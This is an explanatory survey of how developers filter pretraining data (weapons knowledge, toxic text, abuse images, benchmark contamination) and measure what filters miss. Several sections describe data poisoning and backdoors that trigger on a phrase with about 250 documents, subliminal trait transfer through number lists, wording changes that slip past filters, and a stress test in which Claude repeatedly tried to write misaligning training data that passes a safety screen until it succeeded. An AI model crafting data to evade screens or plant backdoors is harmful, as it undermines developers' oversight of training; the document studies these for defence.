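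This protection is strong only by comparison. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such training run costs about $50 and says that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The computing is cheap, but the runs in *Deep Ignorance* did not restore the full score. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing the questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so an attacker who needed only papers might spend far less.

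Maiwald and colleagues tested whether an attacker who has the removed data can undo the filtering. They trained protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, without any viral proteins, then trained them on the removed sequences. This second round of training restored almost all the lost performance and cost at most about $80 in computing time for the largest model.

A developer can make filtered-out knowledge harder to restore by also suppressing it during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training on a filtered corpus with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

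Filtering does much less to prevent a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a model could answer from the abstract of a biology paper. Without the abstract, the filtered models scored near chance, but with it they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore find the information that was removed from its training data. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, but none of the defences worked when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied the text.

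### Anthropic's six classifiers

Chen and colleagues worked on a broader category that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they had no labelled documents. They compared six ways of scoring a document.

| Method | What the score depends on | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | How densely listed weapons-related names occur | Lowest |
| FastText | Words and pairs of neighbouring words | Far below a small language model |
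| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model's training on labelled examples | Low enough to scan the whole corpus |
| Prompted classifier | A large model's reading of a written policy | Too high to scan the whole corpus |
| Loss comparison, fine-tuned | Whether a model trained on harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model | High |
| Loss comparison, prompted | The same, but with harmful examples in the prompt instead of in training | High |

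To test them, Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary science questions as the harmless documents. For the harmful documents, they used answers to WMDP questions from a version of the model without safety refusals. The prompted classifier achieved the F1 of 0.96 mentioned earlier, and the fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94.

The team then trained models on filtered data. The fine-tuned classifier worked on its own, and adding name matching in parallel brought no consistent benefit. The filter stopped working when the prompted classifier reviewed what the fine-tuned one had flagged. A second stage can cause this only by returning important target documents to the corpus. Besides the mismatch between synthetic and real documents, Chen and colleagues suggest that the definition of harm may be too subtle for a simple prompt. The test may also have favoured the prompted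 classifier, because that classifier was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had written the test documents.

Anthropic's headline result is a 33% reduction in harmful capability. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, Chen and colleagues counted only the part above it:

reduction = 1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

This is a sensible way to measure the change, but accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, so the percentage reduction could be between about 25% and 41%. If every answer was either learned or a random guess, the model had learned about 12% of the answers before filtering and 8% after. Its scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

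By the same calculation, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the above-chance score on multiple-choice questions by 42 to 50%. This doesn't show that they were better filters, because the models, questions and categories all differed.

### How precisely a filter can remove dual-use knowledge

Much of biology and chemistry is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help people develop a vaccine or a weapon. A filter that removes only text about weapons may leave most of the model's weapons-related ability intact, while one that also removes the underlying science makes the model less useful to researchers. Experts disagree about how well a filter can avoid both problems.

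O'Brien and colleagues are fairly optimistic. Their keyword list removed nearly a tenth of the data with little effect on most general tests, and they concluded that under-filtering is a more common problem than over-filtering. The protein models of Maiwald and colleagues also lost ability selectively. The largest model became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while its predictions for other proteins hardly changed. But the effect was uneven across viruses, even though species labels define viral proteins neatly. Retroviruses accounted for most of the loss, and the family that includes influenza showed almost none.

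*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), by contrast, argues that keywords can't separate hazardous from benign knowledge because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. It proposes keeping hazardous sentences, putting a special marker in front of them, and training the model to give hazardous answers only when the marker is present. Chen and colleagues object to methods of this kind because the model still learns the harmful material, and a user may be able to extract it. On an open-weight model, a user could also type the marker. Rathi and Radford's token-level filtering, described earlier, is a compromise between removing whole documents and keeping everything.

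Another objection is that a capable model could work out what the filter removed. A reader replying to Kyle O'Brien's forum post about the study argued that a model that has never read about bombs may still know enough physics and chemistry to design one, with further hints from news reports and fiction. Preventing that would mean removing the general science or weakening the model's reasoning. The models in these experiments are too small to settle the question, and the objection becomes stronger as models reason better.

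The main evidence from a larger model is discouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction in biology data. OpenAI expected o4-mini, once trained to stop refusing requests, to outperform gpt-oss on biology tests. But gpt-oss performed about as well as its general ability would predict, and OpenAI concluded that filtering had not brought "easy wins".

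O'Brien finds this hard to reconcile with the positive results from EleutherAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's filter may have missed too much, or larger models may recover more of the filtered knowledge from general science. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the two models differed in other ways and OpenAI did not train an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that filters can remove much of a small model's factual knowledge of a specialised subject without much harm to its other abilities.

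### Harmless text that filters for offensive language remove

Developers used keyword lists to remove obscene and hateful text long before they used them to remove weapons knowledge. The benefits of filtering out toxic text have been less clear. O'Brien and colleagues review experiments in which models trained without it were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any source.

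The best-known case of wrongful removal is C4, a web corpus that Google researchers built in 2019. They dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

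The list disproportionately excluded text by and about minorities. Of the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues checked, those for sexual orientations, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual", were the most likely to appear on excluded pages. A single listed word was enough to exclude a page, so health advice for gay men could be lost. The list also excluded 42% of documents whose language most resembled African American English and 32% of those closest to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% of those closest to White-aligned English.

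In *What Are They Filtering Out*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) checked whether newer filters have the same problem. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, found the names of people listed in the public database Wikidata, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

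| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene-word list, as used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Most of the filters removed mentions of women two to four times as often as mentions of men. Not all of these removals were mistakes, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor. Part of the gap therefore reflects how often the web mentions women in sexual contexts. HateBase was the only filter that removed more mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender. Its most frequent matches included "slave"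 and "blacks", which also occur in ordinary writing about history. The study covers only people prominent enough to be in Wikidata, so the rates for private individuals may differ.

The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged were also flagged by profanity-check, although developers have used both to remove toxic text. Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, were no substitute for these filters. One based on Wikipedia removed about 15% of the mentions but kept more than 90% of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful.

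### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

Image datasets contain some material that is illegal even to possess. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected items of child sexual abuse material among the roughly five billion images in LAION-5B, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel's findings led LAION to withdraw the dataset in 2023.

LAION had run a safety classifier on the images, but it estimated only whether a picture was sexually explicit, so it couldn't distinguish abuse images from legal adult pornography. LAION left many explicit images in the dataset with their classifier scores attached so that users could filter them out. LAION had also tried to detect explicit images of minors automatically, with limited success. Such a detector is hard to build because an ordinary research group can't lawfully collect the images needed to train and test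 it.

The task is harder still because fewer than one in a million images were suspected items. A classifier that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other images would produce about five million false alarms, giving it a precision of roughly 0.06%. Nobody could review that many images by hand, and reviewers would need legal permission to look at them.

Thiel mainly looked for matches to known files. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short codes that a program calculates from images investigators have identified as abuse. A cryptographic hash changes if the file changes at all, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, describes the picture's visual pattern and usually matches even after someone resizes or recompresses the picture. False matches are rare, and researchers can compare hashes without viewing the images.

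Thiel used LAION's scores to choose which images to check, starting with those the classifier rated as almost certainly explicit, and then searched for similar pictures. The total is therefore a minimum, because the audit would probably have missed abuse images that had low scores or that no investigator had catalogued.

LAION used the same approach for the cleaned version of August 2024, comparing the dataset with lists of links and hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. Matching against such lists can be very precise, but it cannot find newly made images. To find those, a developer still needs a classifier and people who are legally allowed to review what it flags.

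## Reworded, translated and deliberately disguised content

A perceptual hash can still match a picture after someone resizes it, but most text filters tolerate much less change. They detect features that were common in their developers' examples, such as particular words, and a document can lose those features while keeping its meaning. Usually the loss is accidental, but sometimes the author is trying to get past the filter.

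### How a change of form defeats a filter

Small wording changes can defeat a word-overlap filter, which searches for runs of consecutive words from a known text. If the filter uses runs of eight words, a 23-word question contains 16 of them. Changing only the eighth and sixteenth words breaks all 16, because every run includes one of the two. The filter would then find no match, even though a person would easily recognise the question.

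Keyword lists have similar gaps. They can miss a translation because it contains none of the listed English words. They can also miss slang that is newer than the list, or a listed word that was misread when the page was scanned, as when software turns "modern" into "modem". A classifier can sometimes rely on the surrounding words, but its developer chose the threshold using ordinary examples. If a page would score 0.95 in standard English but scores 0.6 in slang, a threshold of 0.9 lets the slang version through.

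### Test questions in training data

The best measurements come from attempts to remove benchmark questions from training data. Developers search the data for the questions' text and for canary strings. Because the questions are a fixed list of known texts, researchers can change each one and count how many the filter still finds.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, did this with three subjects from the MMLU exam. Two of the methods they tested flag pairs of texts with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In a third, a language model judges the most similar pairs. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three subjects.

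| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word overlap | 0.82–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings | 0.98–1 | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.94–1 | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1 |
| Embeddings, then a language model | 1 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

An F1 of zero means the overlap filter caught none of the changed questions. But the rewording procedure retried any question that a detector such as word overlap still flagged, so the zeros show that evasion is possible but don't measure how often ordinary rewording succeeds. Embeddings did better, but no single threshold suited every subject. A threshold strict enough to avoid false matches in algebra, where unrelated questions look alike, missed reworded sociology questions.

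Training on reworded test questions can greatly raise a model's score. Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded MMLU questions, and its MMLU score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. The model went through the questions 16 times, far more exposure than a few stray copies would give it.

Nvidia's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more varied test. The team altered every question in two benchmarks in 13 ways, each at four strengths. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On Terminal-Bench, word overlap alone found 26% of the altered questions, embeddings found 61% and a language model found 88%. None of the three wrongly flagged any of 731 questions from a similar benchmark. The next table shows the recall of all three together for some of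 the changes.

| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Wrong characters | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Missing words | 67.1% | 55.3% |

The wrong characters are a rough stand-in for scanning errors. Some of the misses are reasonable, because a question that has lost most of its words may no longer be recognisable. The language model caught nearly all the translations that any of the three methods found. In Nvidia's real pipeline, however, it checks only the pairs selected by the other two methods, which need less compute, so it can't recover anything they miss.

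### Reworded questions in a real corpus

Artificial changes may not resemble the ones that occur on the web, so Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 for existing equivalents of test questions. They used embeddings to find candidates in all the data from the later training stages and in 1% of the pretraining data, then used a language model to judge whether the candidates were equivalent. They found equivalents for 76% of the competitive programming problems in CodeForces and for all of the basic programming exercises in MBPP.

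They then ran published removal methods on the equivalents they had found. The best single method, OpenAI's rule for GPT-4, which looks for 50 matching characters, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the methods combined removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

These rates are so low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, which presumably removed many of the easiest copies. The definition of an equivalent is also broad, covering any item from which a model can learn enough to solve the test question, even if it poses a more general problem. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and almost any large collection of code will contain one. Someone who regards such code as legitimate practice would count far fewer misses. But when Spiesberger and colleagues added artificial equivalents of half the questions in a reasoning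 test to the training data, at the rate they had estimated for real data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without them.

Many developers still rely on word overlap to find benchmark questions in training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, describes removing documents that share runs of eight tokens with a benchmark question, and says this will not find paraphrased or translated questions. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, also warns that overlap searches can miss translations. *FLUX* (2026) calls its training data "contamination-free" after an overlap search flagged 243 of about 62 million documents, but that search would have missed reworded copies.

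### Subliminal learning

A reworded question keeps its meaning, so a better filter can still recognise it. In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from data whose meaning has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat the experiment:

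1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student model often names the teacher's animal. In one test by Nief and colleagues, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

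*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found this works only if the teacher and student start from the same initial model. A likely explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. A student with the same starting weights can most easily imitate those choices by changing in the same direction as the teacher, which also changes its animal preference. In a model with different weights, the same numbers have no such connection to animals.

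No filter that judges meaning could catch this, however accurate it was, because the content of the lists is harmless. The effect depends on both the data and the particular student model, so the same file could change one model and leave another unaffected. A developer would have to filter on something else, such as which model wrote the data. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment that eliminated the effect by ignoring, during training, the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions, but this method requires access to both models.

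The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, but not when they trained all the model's weights. It also largely disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. In the wolf test, removing the instructions reduced the share from 50.4% to 12.9%. Clarke and colleagues did see a trait pass to a student when they trained all the weights, but in most runs it vanished later in training. The risk is probably greatest when a developer trains a model on text generated by a closely related model, and small for ordinary web pages written by people.

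A related problem can occur even when the harmful content is visible and a filter removes it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports an experiment with synthetic records of AI agents using software tools. The researchers removed the harmful actions, but models trained on the rest still became misaligned, meaning they behaved in harmful ways their developers did not want. The researchers could not tell whether the models picked up this tendency from the choice of words or the order of the actions.

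### Data written to pass a screen

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude, as a stress test, to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still misalign a small research model. Claude could keep trying against the screen, and eventually succeeded.

A fixed filter is much weaker against repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will pass, and an attacker who learns from the failures would need fewer. People who post pages on the web usually can't see whether a particular developer's filter removed them. But they can test disguises on any filter whose code is public, and a disguise that works on one filter may work on others.

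Testing suspicious data before using it can also wrongly suggest that the data is safe. Clarke and colleagues studied poisoned data, which someone has altered to give a model a hidden behaviour, and found that adding clean data can strengthen its effect. In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was answering in German when a certain name appeared. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German answers. When the researchers mixed the same examples with 100,000 similar clean ones, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never otherwise. The contrast with the clean examples taught the model when to use German.

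With a different kind of data, the share of misaligned answers under one specific instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. A developer who trained a trial model on the suspicious batch alone would therefore see little or no effect. The size of the effect depends on the clean data. When general instruction data replaced the similar examples, the model gave no German answers. Clarke and colleagues used small models and purpose-built data, and did not test pretraining.

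### About 250 documents

An attacker may need to get very few documents past the filter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the pretraining data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Such a hidden response is called a backdoor.

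With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The researchers saw no successful attack with 100 documents. They also found that in later training stages, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

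Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. The attacker would then need to plant a million poisoned documents in a billion-document corpus, or ten million if a filter caught 90% of them. If 250 are enough, the same filter raises the number only to 2,500.

Suppose that a corpus is safe if at most 100 poisoned documents remain. The recall it needs is then:

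recall needed = 1 − 100 / number of poisoned documents in the corpus

If one document in a million is poisoned, the requirement becomes stricter as the corpus grows:

| Documents in the corpus | Poisoned documents | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 90% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 99% |
| 100 billion | 100,000 | 99.9% |

If the attacker plants only 250 documents regardless of the corpus's size, a recall of 60% is always enough, but precision becomes a problem. A filter with that recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch 150 poisoned documents in any corpus, but it would also remove a million harmless documents from the smallest corpus in the table and 100 million from the largest.

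Real results may be more extreme than these averages because a filter tends to catch or miss an attacker's similar documents together, as it does with duplicate pages.

The 250 figure also comes from a narrow test. Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors, and more complex behaviour might require more documents. They did not check whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that follows pretraining. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The poisoned documents also contained long stretches of random tokens, which an ordinary quality filter would probably have removed.

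## Estimating how much a filter missed

A developer can measure a filter's precision by labelling a sample of the documents it removed. Measuring recall also requires an estimate of how many targets the filter missed, and these are rare and unlabelled among the documents it kept. In the one-billion-document example, the filter removes 10.97 million documents and keeps 989 million, of which 20,000 are targets. That is one target in about 49,000 retained documents, so someone who read 1,000 a day would find one roughly every seven weeks.

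Labelling more of the removed documents doesn't help estimate how many targets a filter missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that splits a collection in two. Two corpora could have identical removed documents, while the retained documents are all harmless in one and all targets in the other. An auditor who labels only removed documents would see the same labels for both corpora and couldn't tell them apart.

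### Random samples of retained documents

The most direct method is to draw retained documents at random and label them. If a share p of the retained documents are targets, the chance that n random documents include none is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest p that a clean sample leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds with 95% confidence, meaning that an auditor who uses it repeatedly will set the limit too low at most one time in twenty. Multiplying the limit by the number of retained documents gives the maximum number of misses, and then:

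guaranteed recall = targets removed / (targets removed + maximum misses)

The table assumes the developer knows that the filter removed 980,000 targets.

| Retained documents labelled, all harmless | Maximum misses | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,967,000 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 297,000 | 77% |
| 100,000 | 29,700 | 97% |
| 150,000 | 19,800 | 98% |

In practice, the developer would label a second sample, drawn from the removed documents, to estimate how many targets the filter removed. This takes little work because 8.9% of the removed documents are targets, and 1,000 labels would usually be enough to estimate that share to within two percentage points. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine a lower limit on the targets removed with an upper limit on the targets missed, and divide the permitted 5% risk of error between the two limits.

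A clean sample of 10,000 doesn't separate good filters from mediocre ones very well. The filter in the example would produce a clean sample 82% of the time, but a filter with only 80% recall would do so 13% of the time.

Even a sample of 150,000 labels would rarely be free of targets that this filter missed. The filter's true residual rate is about 2 in 100,000, so the sample would contain three targets on average and would have about a 5% chance of containing none. With three targets found, the upper limit on the residual rate rises from 3/n to about 7.8/n, which corresponds to at most 51,000 misses and a recall of at least 95%.

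A cleverer search can't reduce the number of labels by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out m misses among N retained documents takes a number of labels proportional to N/m, even if the auditor uses the earlier labels to choose each document. In the example, ruling out 20,000 misses would take at least 44,500 labels on average if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of passing a filter that missed that many and a 5% risk of failing a perfect one.

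The developer also has to finalize the filter before anyone looks at the labels. If the sample contains a miss and the developer adds a keyword to catch it, they need a fresh sample to evaluate the revised filter.

### Documents just below the threshold

A developer can find more misses per label by sampling where they are most likely, such as among documents that scored just below the threshold. Pinterest samples this way to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, which is more likely to sample items with many views and high risk scores from a classifier. The system then divides each result by the item's chance of selection, so that the extra high-risk items don't inflate the estimate. In three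 policy areas, Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label this way as it did by sampling on views alone.

Suppose that 1% of the retained documents in the example scored just below the threshold, and that they include 16,000 of the 20,000 misses. A random sample of 10,000 from this group would contain about 16 targets, enough for a rough estimate. The other 4,000 misses are spread among 979 million documents, and even if a sample of 10,000 from these contained no targets, there could still be up to 294,000 misses among them. Sampling near the threshold therefore helps estimate how many targets the classifier narrowly missed, but it hardly lowers the upper limit on total misses. It could also easily overlook translated or disguised documents, which may have very low scores.

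Favouring high scores too strongly also makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting items in proportion to their scores narrowed the margin of error by 46%. Selecting them in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the margin 2.9 times as wide as it was under proportional selection, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights. *Falcon* (2026), a method for searching document collections with few labels, starts with a uniform 1% sample and then favours both ends of the score range.

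### Labelling errors

Language models have made large samples affordable, and Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day. The harder problem is accuracy, because a labeller's error rate can be far higher than the rate of misses:

measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Here r is the share of targets that the labeller recognises, and f is the share of harmless documents that the labeller wrongly calls targets. If f is 0.1%, a labeller reading 150,000 retained documents will report about 150 false targets along with the three real ones.

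The auditor can solve the formula for p, but only with a very precise value of f. An error of 0.01 percentage points in f would shift the estimate by five times the true residual rate. It is safer to have experts recheck the 150 or so flagged documents.

Rechecking doesn't recover targets that the labeller overlooked. To account for these, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the maximum rate by the smallest share of targets that the labeller can be relied on to recognise. If that share is 80%, a clean sample of 10,000 is consistent with up to 371,000 misses and guarantees a recall of at least 73%. The share is hard to establish because experts disagree too. Dobi and colleagues note that the majority view of three human reviewers differs measurably from a single reviewer's.

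### Planted test items

A tester can add known targets to the corpus and count how many the filter removes:

estimated recall = planted items removed / planted items

Planting test items takes far fewer labels. If the filter removes all of 300 planted items, the rule of three puts its miss rate on such items below 1%. The tester should add the items before the first cleaning step, so that the result covers the whole pipeline, and delete any that remain before training.

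Recall can also be estimated from existing pages whose subject is already known. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which introduces a web corpus with subject labels, tested several filters on known mathematics and code pages. These filters select pages to keep, but recall is calculated the same way for filters that remove them. A filter based on a single subject label found 98.0% of the mathematics pages while selecting 0.5% of the corpus. For code, a filter based on subject and document type found 94.9% of the known pages, and a simple FastText classifier found only 25.2%. The classifier selected more of the corpus (6.4% compared with 4.8%), so its low recall could not be inferred from the volume it selected.

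Testers plant the kinds of items they think of, and the corpus may contain other kinds. Suppose 60% of the documents a filter should remove are technical papers, of which it catches 99%, and 40% are forum posts, of which it catches 70%. A tester who plants only papers will report 99% recall, when the true figure is 87%. The 98% recall reported in *Deep Ignorance* has the same limitation, because it was measured on scientific papers and rewrites of them.

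Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose a more systematic test. The auditor takes a random sample of real targets, generates variants such as paraphrases, misspellings and scanning errors, and counts how many the filter misses. The guarantee covers only the kinds of variant the auditor generated.

### Comparing two filters

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two filters. If the first finds n1 confirmed targets, the second finds n2, and some appear in both sets, then:

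estimated total = n1 × n2 / overlap

The first filter's recall is then overlap / n2, the share of the second filter's targets that it also found.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many betting markets on African and Latin American topics a keyword search missed. In a random sample of 2,000 markets, the keyword search found 49 that mentioned the regions and a classifier based on meaning found 56, with 30 found by both. With a correction for small samples, the estimated total is 90.9, so the keyword search had a recall of about 54%. But 24 of the 26 markets that only the classifier found were about sport or otherwise outside the study's scope. The keyword search found six of the seven political and civic markets that mattered to the study.

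The formula assumes that a target caught by one filter is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second. Filters that rely on the same words break this assumption. Suppose two filters each catch 800,000 of the million targets in the example. If they work independently, they both catch the same 640,000 targets, and the formula gives the correct total. If they have 780,000 in common because they use similar keywords, the estimated total is only 821,000, and each filter appears to have a recall of 97.5%, though its true recall is 80%. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) describes the same bias in public health and demography, where people on one list are often more likely to be on another.

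Real filters can overlap heavily too. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the profanity-check classifier flagged about 90% of the sentences that the Perspective classifier flagged. If every flagged sentence were truly harmful, capture-recapture would give profanity-check an estimated recall of about 90%, but its true recall could be much lower if the two classifiers miss the same sentences. The second filter should therefore work as differently as possible from the first, though targets that both miss will still go undetected.

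In the betting study, researchers found their most serious omission by searching the source archive for markets that should have been in their dataset. A step meant to save time had dropped markets that named a country's leader but not the country, such as those that mentioned Nicolás Maduro but not Venezuela. A later sample weighted by trading volume showed that the original procedure had captured only 63% of the value of the relevant high-value markets. When sampling for missed documents, a developer could similarly give more weight to those that the training mix repeats.

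### Tests on the finished model

A developer can also question the finished model about the excluded subject, or measure how well it predicts target documents that were never in its corpus. According to Glarou and Jaggi, a model's predictions of target text improve quickly when even a few target documents pass the filter. They therefore set their filter to remove 99% of medical documents at a precision of 45%. At the threshold with the highest F1, 15% of the medical documents would have stayed in the corpus.

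To estimate leakage from a test result, the developer would need comparison models trained with known amounts of target text. A poor score alone doesn't show that the data is absent, because the model may not have learned from it or the test may cover something else. Liu's historical Chinese model, for example, passed its leakage tests even though its corpus contained later books. A good score doesn't show that the data is present either, because a model may work out an answer from permitted material.

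### Recall in legal document review

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, which it often finds by searching large archives with keywords or classifiers. Lawyers have argued for years about the documents these searches miss. The documents a search doesn't select are called the null set, and the share of them that is relevant is called elusion. The null set corresponds to the documents a filter retains, and elusion to the filter's residual rate.

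In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a drug-pricing case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a random sample of the null set (the documents the search did not return) with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. The drug company had objected to the cost but offered no evidence of it. The court noted that the search did not have to be perfect and treated sampling as a reasonable way to learn how much the search had missed.

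*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that this margin of error is just an indirect way of asking for a random sample of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in legal review on the exact number, 2,399. A sample of this size is far too small for rare targets. In the one-billion-document example, finding no misses in a sample of 2,400 would still allow 1.2 million misses overall and guarantee a recall of only 44%.

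Limits on elusion can be just as misleading. In July 2026 a California magistrate judge approved a protocol in *James v. Cerebras* that capped elusion at 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). In an earlier trade-secrets case, LiquiFi would have met that limit despite missing about 96% of the relevant documents. The special magistrate's report in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *WorkCo, Inc. v. LiquiFi, Inc* (2025) describes how LiquiFi reviewed more than 12,000 documents and handed over 332. Later sampling showed that only 2.5 to 3% of its documents were relevant and that it had handed over less than 4% of those, so its elusion was under 3%. After LiquiFi's new lawyers redesigned the search, it handed over 8,267 relevant documents, and its recall, estimated from samples, was between 88% and 98%.

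In the one-billion-document example, targets make up 0.1% of the corpus, so a developer who ran no filter would still meet a 3% limit.

Litigants can't always make the other side disclose these figures. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a judge refused to order LinkedIn to provide elusion estimates for its AI-assisted review, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* contrasts this ruling with a July 2026 order by another court in the same district requiring a party to produce a sample. The podcast host Kelly Twigger notes that the disclosures in one AI review protocol were made only because the parties had agreed to them, since federal rules required none of them. Someone who wants a developer to report recall would be wise to agree on the method before the filter runs.

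### When the corpus is secret

Outsiders can apply most of these methods to a public corpus, as Hong and colleagues did with CommonPool and Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3's training data. If the corpus is secret, they can usually test only the model. *RECAP* (2025) describes an automated system that repeatedly prompts a model to reproduce passages from books. It extracted at most one passage per book and model from books outside the training data, compared with thousands from the other groups of books. Extracting many passages is therefore strong evidence that a book was in the corpus, but extracting none is only weak evidence that it was absent, because models don't memorise everything they train on.

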